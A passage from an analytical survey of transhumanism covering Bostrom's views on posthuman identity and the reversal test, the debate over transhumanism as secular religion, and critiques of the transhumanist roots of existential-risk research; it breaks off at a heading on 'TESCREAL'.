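Bostrom thinks people could become posthuman without losing their identity. The case for survival is strongest if the change is gradual and freely chosen at each step, adds capacities without removing old ones, and leaves the person with their memories, many of their basic desires and their relationships. It should also fit their life story. Extending healthy life threatens identity least, because someone who stopped ageing overnight would still wake up as themselves.

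The philosopher Walter Glannon disagrees even about longevity. He argues that a future self matters to you in the relevant way only if memories, plans and intentions connect the two of you, and that these links could not span 200 years or so. Bostrom answers that people can form plans lasting centuries and that better memory would preserve the connection. He adds that Glannon's argument would make growing up undesirable for a small child, since adults barely remember early childhood and small children do not plan decades ahead.

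The comparison with childhood is a strong argument against the idea that large mental changes are always bad for the person who undergoes them. It is a weaker argument for changing adults, who usually have settled commitments that a small child lacks. Bostrom concedes that becoming posthuman could be bad for Bloggs overall if Bloggs is deeply committed to a wife who wants him to stay human, but considers such cases exceptional.

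### The reversal test

People may also misjudge enhancement because they favour whatever they are used to. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of two groups of California electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable option.

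Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs. Suppose the average IQ is 100 and a safe treatment would raise everyone's score by 10 points on today's scale. A critic says this would make the world worse, because cleverer people would get bored more easily and invent more destructive weapons. The test is to ask her about a treatment that would lower the average to 90. If she thinks that would also make things worse, she must believe that 100 is better than both 90 and 110. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present average were better than the nearby alternatives, so she needs to explain why it is.

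Someone who opposes both raising and lowering a trait might have a good reason to keep it at its present level. She could argue that evolution has already produced the best level, though Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness and that conditions have changed. For example, the extra food a bigger brain needs used to be a serious burden and no longer is. She could also object to the cost of the change itself. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles, so she could reasonably reject it even if our present height is no better in itself.

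Or she could appeal to risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that an average of 110 would bring a benefit of 1 unit and a 5% chance that it would bring a disaster with a loss of 100 units. The expected result is 0.95 − 5, or a loss of about 4 units, so she can oppose the treatment without bias. Bostrom and Ord would ask her to include unexpected benefits and the chance that cleverer people would prevent disasters. Those are fair demands, but the test cannot settle the resulting disagreement about the numbers.

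To deal with such explanations, Bostrom and Ord propose a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose that a poison in the water is about to lower the average from 100 to 90, and that a permanent gene therapy can add 10 points to offset this. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and the average starts rising toward 110. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to stop this. But letting the average rise has the same result as using the therapy when there was no poison, so it is hard to object to the consequences in one case and accept them in the other.

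The reversal test seriously challenges people who object to a modest increase because of its consequences, but it is a weaker challenge to those who object for other reasons. Michael Sandel, for example, thinks parents should be open to traits in their children that they did not choose. He seems to want parents to have less control than they have now, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass the test. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that critics can also meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

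When critics fail the test, this removes one reason for trusting their judgement, but it does not establish that enhancement is good. The test is also least informative about the changes that matter most to transhumanists, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it is less conclusive about very large changes. Someone who rejects both an average of 50 and an average of 200 might think the best level is 120 rather than 100, and that 200 is far above it.

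### What people want and what is good for them

Evidence about what people want is much easier to collect than evidence about what is good for them. As Bostrom writes in his 2008 paper, "That people desire X does not imply that X is desirable." Even agreement among the best available judges would not prove that X is desirable, because nobody is perfectly rational and fully informed. He treats such agreement as evidence, which further information could overturn.

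People's answers about long life vary with the question. In a 2005 survey that Bostrom cites, 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or more, given what they expected old age to be like. But 64% said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise and avoid alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people used the first question to show that they had come to terms with death. A simpler possible explanation is that they imagined a healthier old age when answering the second. Either way, such surveys are a poor guide to how long a life would be good for people.

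Old people know more about what old age is like than younger people do. In 1998 Tsevat and colleagues asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41% would give up no time at all, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The patients valued their remaining time more than the people who spoke on their behalf expected. Bostrom takes findings like these as support for longer healthy lives, since a year in good health should be worth more than a year in hospital. He acknowledges a possible bias, because people close to death may cling to life out of irrational fear.

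Measures of well-being do not depend on people's wish to go on living. In a 1998 survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries, Diener and Suh found that life satisfaction rose slightly from people's twenties to their eighties, although they had fewer pleasant feelings. In 2000, Kunzmann and colleagues studied people aged 70 to 103. After adjusting for health problems, they found that older participants reported more pleasant feelings and fewer unpleasant ones, which suggests that poor health does more than age itself to make later life unpleasant. But both studies compared different people at different ages, and the unhappiest may have been more likely to die early or decline to take part. The studies provide decent evidence that a few more healthy years would be good for most people, but almost no evidence about what life would be like at 170.

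Research on adaptation makes it harder to predict how much people would gain from enhancement. Many able-bodied people think that life with paraplegia would not be worth living, but most people who have paraplegia find that it is. This shows how badly people can misjudge a life they have never lived, and enthusiasts for posthuman life may be making the same mistake. People might also get used to improvements. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that life events have little long-term effect on well-being and that it depends largely on genes. If that were right, better memory or a longer life might leave people no happier from day to day, and a treatment that raised their normal mood might do more for their happiness.

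Later research has found that adaptation is often incomplete. The psychologist Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that people in large German and British surveys who became disabled had lasting falls in life satisfaction. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist and colleagues reported that Swedish winners of large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. The lottery study is only indirect evidence about enhancement, because money is not a mental capacity, but it counts against the idea that people always return to their original level of satisfaction.

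The evidence on intelligence is thinner. Bostrom has the impression that gifted people are at least as keen as others to improve their gifts, which would suggest that the benefits do not run out at the top of the human range. He calls this anecdotal and notes that outstanding musicians may have been unusually eager to improve from the start, so their eagerness may not come from being good at music.

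## The view that transhumanism is a secular form of religious hope

Christians have long hoped to overcome death, to receive transformed bodies and to see history end in a new world. Some transhumanists hope for much the same things from technology, and several scholars of religion conclude that transhumanism is an eschatology without God. An eschatology is a doctrine about the end of history, judgement, and the final state of persons and the world.

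Scholars who hold this view point to themes that transhumanism shares with religion, to the religious thinkers among its forerunners, and to what the movement does for its adherents. These kinds of evidence need to be checked separately, because two movements can share a theme without either having borrowed it, and a movement with religious forerunners may no longer work like a religion.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

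In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation in the present world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books on robotics and artificial intelligence.

In texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, good people suffer because evil rules the world. God will soon defeat it, establish a perfect kingdom and give the faithful glorified bodies. Nothing can prevent this, because it is God's plan. Geraci (2010) argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil tell a similar story. In their books, people suffer because they have bodies, which make them learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Technology will soon free them by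 letting them upload their minds into machines and live on in cyberspace. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that orderly systems such as human culture develop exponentially, takes the place of the divine plan. The story also includes a resurrection, because Moravec and Kurzweil expect future computers to simulate the dead very accurately. They think a person is a pattern and not a particular body, so such a copy would be as good as the original.

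These two authors see a close likeness, and Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest". But parts of the parallel are strained. Revelation describes a struggle between good and evil, whereas Geraci and Robinson, in a later summary of the thesis, begin with a division between mind and body. Paul expected the dead to rise with glorified bodies, while an uploaded mind could exist without a body.

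The case also rests on a few writers. Geraci acknowledges that robotics research does not depend on their promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books, but they did not necessarily believe what they read. Most transhumanists also do not share the whole story. In 2008, only a minority expected a singularity by 2050, and someone can want 150 healthy years in their own body without expecting any break in history.

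Geraci's comparison with Japan is more persuasive evidence that religious background matters. Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. These ideas made robots welcome in ordinary life but did not include the hope of escaping the body. If the hope of uploading came from working with robots alone, it should be about as prominent in Japan as in America. Still, the two countries differ in many other ways, and Geraci admits that scholars know very little about how other religious traditions, such as India's, might affect robotics.

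### Fedorov, Teilhard de Chardin and Huxley

Those who argue that transhumanism descends from religion often start with Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox ascetic. He argued that humanity should unite in the common task of controlling nature, abolishing death and using science to raise everyone who had ever died. Christians expected God to raise the dead, but Fedorov thought God had assigned the work to people. He also thought it unjust for the living to enjoy progress while their ancestors stayed dead. His ideas influenced pioneers of Russian space travel, and the Russian transhumanist association founded in 2003 adopted them in its declaration.

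Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that evolution had already surrounded the earth with a layer of thought, the "noosphere", and would eventually bring human minds together at an "Omega Point" in union with God. Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. Huxley had published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927, and he first sketched transhumanism as a new religion.

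This evidence is uneven. The Russian transhumanists' debt to Fedorov and Huxley's religious ambitions are both documented, although Max More denies that the modern movement took its name from Huxley. Other links are weaker. The futurist John Smart has often noted that Teilhard's vision resembles his own scenario of a global mind made up of people and machines, but this doesn't show that he borrowed it from Teilhard. Kurzweil has speculated about using technology to bring back his dead father, an idea that resembles Fedorov's, but people who have lost a parent could easily want this without Fedorov's influence.

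Transhumanism also has ancestors who hoped to gain the same things through science. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) describes researchers working on "the prolongation of life", and Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and William Godwin thought that reason might one day conquer disease and even death. In the 1920s the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people colonising space in mechanical bodies. Bacon was a Christian, so the religious and scientific traditions are hard to separate. A historian who traces only the religious tradition will naturally conclude that transhumanism has religious origins.

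### What transhumanism does for its adherents

The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a "secular faith". She argues that it functions as a religion because it has authoritative texts and leaders and gives people meaning, a moral vision and a story about where history is going. She applies the label to the whole movement, though she recognises that the wish to enhance people now is largely secular and that religious themes are much stronger in hopes for immortality in cyberspace.

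Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, think this overlooks important differences. They also find two of her claims hard to reconcile. She classes transhumanism as a new religious movement, and scholars she relies on describe such movements as small groups with esoteric knowledge. But she also quotes Geraci approvingly when he describes the hope for machine immortality as a "technoreligion for the masses".

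Whether transhumanism counts as a religion depends largely on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the working out of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily meets this definition, which is broad enough to include much science fiction as well. The philosopher Boris Rähme uses a narrower definition, which requires a commitment to supernatural beings or to impersonal processes with a moral purpose, and concludes that transhumanism is a secular ideology. Even by this standard, Kurzweil is a borderline case, because he describes evolution as a process that will eventually wake up the whole universe.

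Horváth and Lovász prefer to ask what transhumanists experience. They draw on *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), in which the American philosopher and psychologist William James gave four marks of mystical states. Such states are hard to put into words, seem to convey deep knowledge, pass quickly, and make people feel that a greater power has taken hold of them. James had taken nitrous oxide and thought it had taught him something about consciousness, so he did not dismiss experiences for having a chemical cause. He judged them by their "fruits, not roots", meaning their effects on a person's life. By this standard, an experience from a drug or virtual reality could be as valuable as one from prayer.

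Horváth and Lovász's main example is a woman who needed urgent medical treatment during childbirth. She later described her gratitude to the "beloved machines" that had given life to her and her son. They find all the hallmarks of Jamesian experience in her account. Her sense of depending on a greater power fits, but she seems to have had little trouble putting the experience into words. She was a Mormon as well as a transhumanist, so her religion may explain how she understood it. Another of their examples, Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", describes unimaginable bliss, but its narrator is a fictional posthuman. The examples make it plausible that technology can give people religious experiences, but they don't establish that transhumanists without another religion commonly have them. Horváth and Lovász themselves call for more empirical research.

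### Two Catholic statements of 2026

The Catholic Church criticised transhumanism in two documents in 2026. In both, the Church accepts that people are right to long for something beyond their present limits, but says that technology cannot satisfy this longing. Neither document's main objection is that transhumanism is a rival religion.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which the Vatican authorised for publication in February, distinguishes four ways people can respond to knowing they are finite. They can treat finitude as absolute, escape from it into a "fictitious infinity", try to come to terms with it, or live with the tension between the finite and the infinite while hoping for fulfilment as a gift. The Commission recommends the last, which it thinks Christ makes possible.

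The Commission calls transhumanism a philosophical movement that seeks "immanent immortality", or endless life within this world. It sees this as expressing a presumption "both naive and arrogant". It treats posthumanism separately, as the view that no human form deserves preservation and that the boundary between people and machines is fluid. It regards this view as a kind of escapism. Bostrom uses "posthuman" differently, to mean a being with greatly extended capacities.

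The charge of naivety fits some transhumanists much better than others. Kurzweil presents progress as practically unstoppable, but Bostrom has warned since the early 2000s that the technologies he hopes for could cause human extinction. Many transhumanists also want to live much longer but don't expect to live forever. The Commission could correctly answer that even a thousand years of life would leave people finite, but this is no objection to people who only want a longer life.

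In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May, Leo XIV (2026) describes transhumanism and posthumanism as an ideological background in some centres of technological power. He welcomes progress that relieves suffering and does not oppose technology itself, but he objects to a vision that devalues human limits and promises "a purely technical form of 'salvation'". He argues that if people come to see human beings as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are less worthy, and the most vulnerable will suffer for the sake of the supposed improvement of the species.

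That is partly a prediction, and the encyclical gives no evidence that support for enhancement makes people value the weak less. But the history of eugenics, which Huxley supported, makes the worry reasonable. Leo also writes that people often flourish through their limits, and that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire. This directly opposes David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering. Love clearly exposes people to grief, but it is less clear why it would need every other kind of pain, such as the pain of cancer.

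Leo writes that Christianity has its own idea of becoming "more than human", through a relationship with God and by God's grace. Christians and transhumanists therefore agree that people should transcend their present condition, but disagree about what that would mean and who could bring it about.

### Christian and transhumanist hopes compared

The table sets out the main differences. Christians disagree among themselves about the last things, and so do transhumanists, so it gives common positions.

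| | Christian eschatology | Transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | God, with or without human help | People, using science and technology |
| Certainty | God has promised the outcome | Most make it conditional; a few think it inevitable |
| Judgement and grace | God judges everyone, and salvation is a gift | Neither has a place; benefits depend on invention and access |
| The dead | God will raise them | Most are gone for good; cryonics or simulation might restore some |
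| Source of knowledge | Revelation, scripture and tradition | Observation, experiment and extrapolation |
| What would show it to be wrong | Proof that Christ did not rise | Proof that the technology is impossible; for dated forecasts, a missed date |

The deepest difference concerns moral failure. In Christian teaching, people need forgiveness as well as rescue from death, and a cruel person who lived for a thousand years would still need it. Most transhumanists treat ageing as a technical problem, which medicine could solve for cruel and kind people alike. Moravec thinks that beings who fail to keep up with their neighbours are likely to be eaten, which somewhat resembles the separation of the saved from the lost, except that their fate wouldn't depend on whether they had done wrong.

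Christianity also offers far more to the dead than transhumanism does. A cure for ageing would come too late for everyone who had already died, an injustice that troubled Fedorov. Kurzweil's idea of simulating the dead would help only if enough information about them survived. A simulation based on a man's letters and photographs might talk convincingly like him, but nobody could check its memories of anything he never recorded. Christians face a related puzzle about what makes a resurrected person the same one who died, but they can suppose that God remembers everything about that person.

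The two hopes are more alike in how hard they are to refute. Most churches set no date for the end, so no amount of waiting can refute their expectation. The philosopher John Hick compared believers to travellers who will learn whether their road leads to a Celestial City only when they reach the last bend. If there is no life after death, nobody will exist after death to discover the mistake. Christian hope does depend on a claim about the past, however, since Paul wrote to the Corinthians that their faith is in vain if Christ has not been raised.

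Bostrom's forecast that people will sooner or later be able to become posthuman also has no deadline. But unlike the Christian hope, it depends on particular technologies that scientists can test, and it would become less credible if all of them kept failing.

### Believers who combine the two

The religious and technological hopes conflict only if God's action excludes human action, and Mormon transhumanists deny that it does. Their church teaches that human beings can progress towards becoming like God. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association, regard technology as one way people take part in God's continuing creation. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon association, writes that the dead are "only absent for a moment" and that the living will meet them again.

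The Christian Transhumanist Association holds a similar view on more traditional grounds. Its members believe that God is renewing creation and calls people to help, including by working against illness and death. Leo XIV takes a similar position when he writes that technological innovation can represent human participation in the divine act of creation. He differs in insisting that the fulfilment people need is beyond every power of created nature.

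There are Buddhist versions too. Michael LaTorra argues that transhumanists who try to benefit others are already fulfilling the vow of a bodhisattva, who works for the good of all beings.

These believers are a minority in a movement that mostly expects progress to come from human effort. But they complicate the claim that transhumanism is a substitute for religion, because they have kept their religion. They also show that someone can be a transhumanist by the movement's own definition and still expect salvation from God.

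### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Geraci and Tirosh-Samuelson follow a much older argument, best known from the German philosopher Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* (1949). Löwith argued that the Greeks and Romans saw history as a cycle, and that people learned from Judaism and Christianity to see it as a line leading to fulfilment. Modern people stopped believing in God's plan but continued to expect a better future. In this respect, Löwith wrote, "we are still Jews and Christians", even if we don't think of ourselves that way. If he was right, the transhumanist belief that history has a direction comes from the Bible.

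Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He noted that "secularisation" once meant the seizure of church property, and argued that anyone making such a charge should be able to identify what was taken and show that the Church was the rightful owner. He thought Löwith could not do this. In Christian eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extend into the future something they already observe, such as the growth of knowledge. Blumenberg traced their belief to sources such as astronomy, where results accumulate over many lifetimes, and early modern disputes about whether living writers could equal the ancients.

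He argued that progress so often resembles a religious hope because Christianity had taught people to expect an account of history as a whole. When many stopped accepting the Christian account, they still expected one, and they stretched the modest idea of progress to provide it. On this view, a modern idea can take over the role of a Christian one without descending from it.

Blumenberg's distinction works well for gradual life extension, which continues ordinary medicine, but less well for the singularity. Kurzweil starts from existing trends, as Blumenberg says believers in progress do, but he predicts an event after which people can no longer foresee or direct history. The event's cause lies within history, but its result looks like a break with it. The distinction is also too sharp for Christianity, since some Christians have expected the world to improve gradually before Christ's return.

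The political theorist Judith Shklar made a related objection in 1965, when she denied that communism was a form of millennialism because it never promised eternal salvation. Most transhumanists do not promise it either, so her objection would also apply to them, but not to those who expect to live forever as software.

*The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of *Apocalypse without God*, shows that many claims of religious influence wrongly treat similar images as proof. A text influenced by a religious tradition will probably share its images, but a text can also share them without that influence, just as a driveway can be wet from a sprinkler rather than rain. When President George W. Bush announced strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that terrorists might hide in caves. Two scholars heard an allusion to a passage in Revelation where the powerful hide from God's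 anger, but Bush may have mentioned caves simply because the terrorists were hiding in them.

As a remedy, the chapter proposes claiming influence only where a secular thinker explicitly mentions apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. This will miss some real influences, because people do not always know or admit where their ideas came from, but it is a useful check on scholars who expect to find religion everywhere. The Russian transhumanists' use of Fedorov meets this standard, but the word "beatitude" in Bostrom's letter does not, nor does Kurzweil's hope of living forever alone.

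### Why ancestry does not show a belief to be false

Even if Löwith was right and transhumanism does descend from Christian hope, that would not make it false. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. But the theory could have religious appeal and still be true, and in the 1960s the discovery of faint microwave radiation from every direction persuaded most of these physicists that the universe had a hot, dense beginning.

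Likewise, whether a medical treatment can stop cells from ageing does not depend on whether the hope behind it has religious origins. Calling transhumanism a religion is also a poor way to discredit it among religious people. The Catholic critics do not use this argument, because they think the older, religious hope is true.

The origins of a belief do matter when its holders ask others to rely on their judgement. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading is no evidence of the temperature. Similarly, if Kurzweil would have predicted the return of the dead whatever the state of computing, his confidence gives nobody else a reason to expect it. Others would then have to assess the evidence he cites, which might still be good. How believers respond when a prediction fails is one sign of whether they were following the evidence.

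James's rule about fruits and roots is a sensible way to judge whether an experience has made someone kinder or less afraid. But it cannot show whether a forecast is correct, because a false belief that medicine will soon end ageing might comfort people as much as a true one.

### Hughes on millennial habits of thought

The comparison with religion can also help transhumanists notice their own biases. Hughes (2008) uses it this way in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, arguing that people who think about technological utopias and catastrophes fall into patterns familiar from millennial movements, which expect a radically better age on earth.

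Hughes's typology starts with Christian disagreements about the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before this reign, after disasters that people cannot prevent. Postmillennialists expect him to return after it and think people can help build the good age first. Amillennialists do not expect a literal future reign and usually take the thousand years to mean the present age of the Church. Hughes adds a messianic pattern, in which people look to a saviour, and distinguishes utopian expectations from apocalyptic ones.

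People can follow these patterns without believing in God. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of millenarian movements, suggests that hope for a technological golden age could be a form of postmillennialism. Someone who thinks this way may underestimate the dangers along the way. A secular counterpart of the premillennialist may treat disaster as certain and see no point in trying to prevent it. Hughes wants people to separate reasonable estimates of risk from the expectations they bring to them, but he does not conclude that the hopes or fears are groundless. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), Lincoln Cannon called Hughes's article excellent, so at least one religious transhumanist did not take the comparison as an insult.

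Hughes's evidence for these biases is indirect. He cites studies in which culture and personality affected how people saw risks such as handguns and nuclear power. He then argues that deeper, millennial biases affect how people think about threats to the whole species. That is plausible, but the studies he cites mostly concerned much smaller dangers.

One of Hughes's examples also shows how easily comparing a belief to religion can turn into dismissing it. He placed Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in the messianic group because it hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from a hostile one, and he regarded this as magical thinking. The plan does resemble the expectation of a saviour, but that resemblance is not evidence about whether a hostile superintelligence is possible or whether a friendly one could stop it.

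## The view that existential-risk research rests on transhumanist values

Some critics think existential-risk research still depends on the values of its transhumanist founders. If it does, people who do not want a posthuman future have less reason to accept its priorities and advice. The critics' best evidence is Nick Bostrom's definition of "existential risk".

### Bostrom's two definitions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It divided such risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the second half of the definition to the destruction of that life's potential for "desirable future development". It also replaced the four classes with new ones based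 on technological maturity, Bostrom's term for capabilities that give close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The table pairs each old class with its nearest new one, though the match is rough.

| 2002 class | What happens | Nearest 2013 class | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
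| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and permanently flawed way |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events ruin for good |

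Of Bostrom's four 2002 classes of existential risk, only bangs make no reference to posthumanity. In the other three, humanity loses a good posthuman future. One kind of crunch is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman is too difficult for anyone ever to manage. Bostrom counted this as an existential disaster even though people might live as well as they do now. He concluded that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be nil, because never developing a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. This conclusion follows from his definition, but it gives people who don't want a posthuman future no reason to welcome technology.

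In the same paper, whether an outcome counts as an existential disaster depends partly on what "desirable" means. Bostrom raised, but did not settle, the question of whether a desirable posthuman world would include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it would, even a smooth transition eighty years from now could be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died by then.

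The 2013 classes do not mention posthumans, and technological maturity differs from posthumanity, since a society could be able to enhance people and choose not to. But transhumanist values do appear in the paper. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, so it need not be a catastrophe if altered descendants replace *Homo sapiens*. He adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

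These texts leave little doubt that transhumanist values shaped the concept of existential risk, but how much those values shaped the research is less clear. In 2002 Bostrom considered crunches much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. In 2013 he observed that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, which people can fear regardless of their views on enhancement.

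In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project". This gives transhumanists a reason to study existential risk, but it does not mean that everyone who studies it must be a transhumanist.

### Cremer and Kemp on the "techno-utopian approach"

The most detailed criticism came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that its original and most influential approach is "techno-utopian". Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They kept the argument in a revised chapter, *Democratising Risk* (2024). In their account the approach has three pillars:

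- transhumanism, which they describe as the position that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living
- total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who could exist
- strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate at least some of our most important choices.

Together these support the argument that advanced technology could fill the future with enormous numbers of very happy posthumans, that failing to create that future would be an existential catastrophe, and that we therefore have an overwhelming duty to avoid that failure.

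Cremer and Kemp support their claim about influence with citation counts. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers proposing a different framework had 24. These counts are good evidence that researchers know his definitions, but weaker evidence that they accept them, since critics cite the papers too.

Few authors hold the whole set of views. Cremer and Kemp recognise this and call the approach an ideal type, a simplified model that real cases fit to different degrees, as countries fit the model of capitalism. This is a reasonable way to describe a tradition, but it limits what their criticism can establish about any one author. For example, objections to transhumanism do not apply to a longtermist who has no interest in enhancement. In a footnote to the 2021 version, they accept that each criticism applies to a publication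 only to the extent that the publication relies on the relevant part of the approach.

The pillars can also be held separately. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most minds ran on computers. Only the larger figure depends on a transhumanist technology. The smaller one is still so large that a total utilitarian who wanted only ordinary people living ordinary lives on other planets would think the far future mattered more than anything now at stake. Transhumanism has more effect on which outcomes count as failures than on how much the future matters.

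Højme's critique *Whose Survival?* (2019) divides the foundations of Bostrom's argument differently, into a rule to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, Derek Parfit's population ethics, and the assumption that there are general human values. The last of these raises the question, which Cremer and Kemp also press, of whose idea of a desirable future the field has adopted.

### A billion years without major progress

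Cremer and Kemp illustrate the problem with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both this future and extinction in a nuclear war next year are existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

They are right about the classification, because in this future humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It is less clear that Bostrom must treat stagnation and extinction as equally bad. He calls them "of comparable seriousness", and his figures suggest why. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time and each lives for a century, then a billion years contain 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. He estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could produce 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.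 The stagnant future would therefore contain about one part in 10³⁶ of the possible lives, which is hardly better than none as a share of the total.

But 10¹⁶ lives is more than a million times the number of people alive today. A total utilitarian would think a billion good years enormously better than extinction, even if both fell far short of the best possible future. Using one term for both outcomes obscures this difference.

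In one of his two replies to the charge that his definition assumes too much, Bostrom points out that an existential catastrophe does not have to be bad, all things considered, to meet the definition. This is consistent, but few people will understand the word "catastrophe" that way.

His better reply is that we may be confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open for wiser descendants. Someone who dislikes the idea of posthumans could accept this. It explains why a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement might be a mistake, since later generations could not reverse it. It does less to explain why the billion-year future would be a mistake. If every generation were free to develop new technology but, after careful thought, preferred not to, humanity would never reach technological maturity even though nobody had lost any options.

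### Whether the values discourage stopping dangerous technology

Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian approach leads to dangerous policies. They put the risk of extinction from natural causes at no more than about 0.05% per century. Researchers' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century include one in six and more than one in four. The difference comes mainly from human activities, especially new technology. Stopping development of the most dangerous technologies would be an obvious response, but stopping permanently would not be safe if never reaching technological maturity is also an existential catastrophe.

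Bostrom instead recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments could promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Cremer and Kemp question how anyone could tell decades ahead which technologies will be safer. They also see no reason to think that adjusting the speed of many connected technologies would be easier than banning a few.

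Bostrom's preference may have come from a belief about what is feasible. In 2002 he argued that no ban could be fully enforced, and that with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. People without transhumanist values could accept that argument. Cremer and Kemp answer that countries have restrained technology before. After the United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and it seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that restraint is possible, but weather weapons were of doubtful use, so the example is weak evidence that countries would restrain technologies that promise large profits.

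Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that it is unclear whether techno-utopians think halting technology is impossible or undesirable. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us". He also argued that, in an extreme case, states should be ready to use force to stop dangerous nanotechnology from spreading until reliable defences existed. His position therefore allowed for stopping a technology temporarily, but his definition counts a permanent halt to technological development as a disaster.

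Later events weaken the claim that people in the field rarely ask how to stop dangerous developments. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended transhumanism as simplified humanism, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The same year the Future of Life Institute, a prominent existential-risk organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in such training. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. These calls do not refute the narrower claim that transhumanists are reluctant to give up such technologies permanently.

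### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

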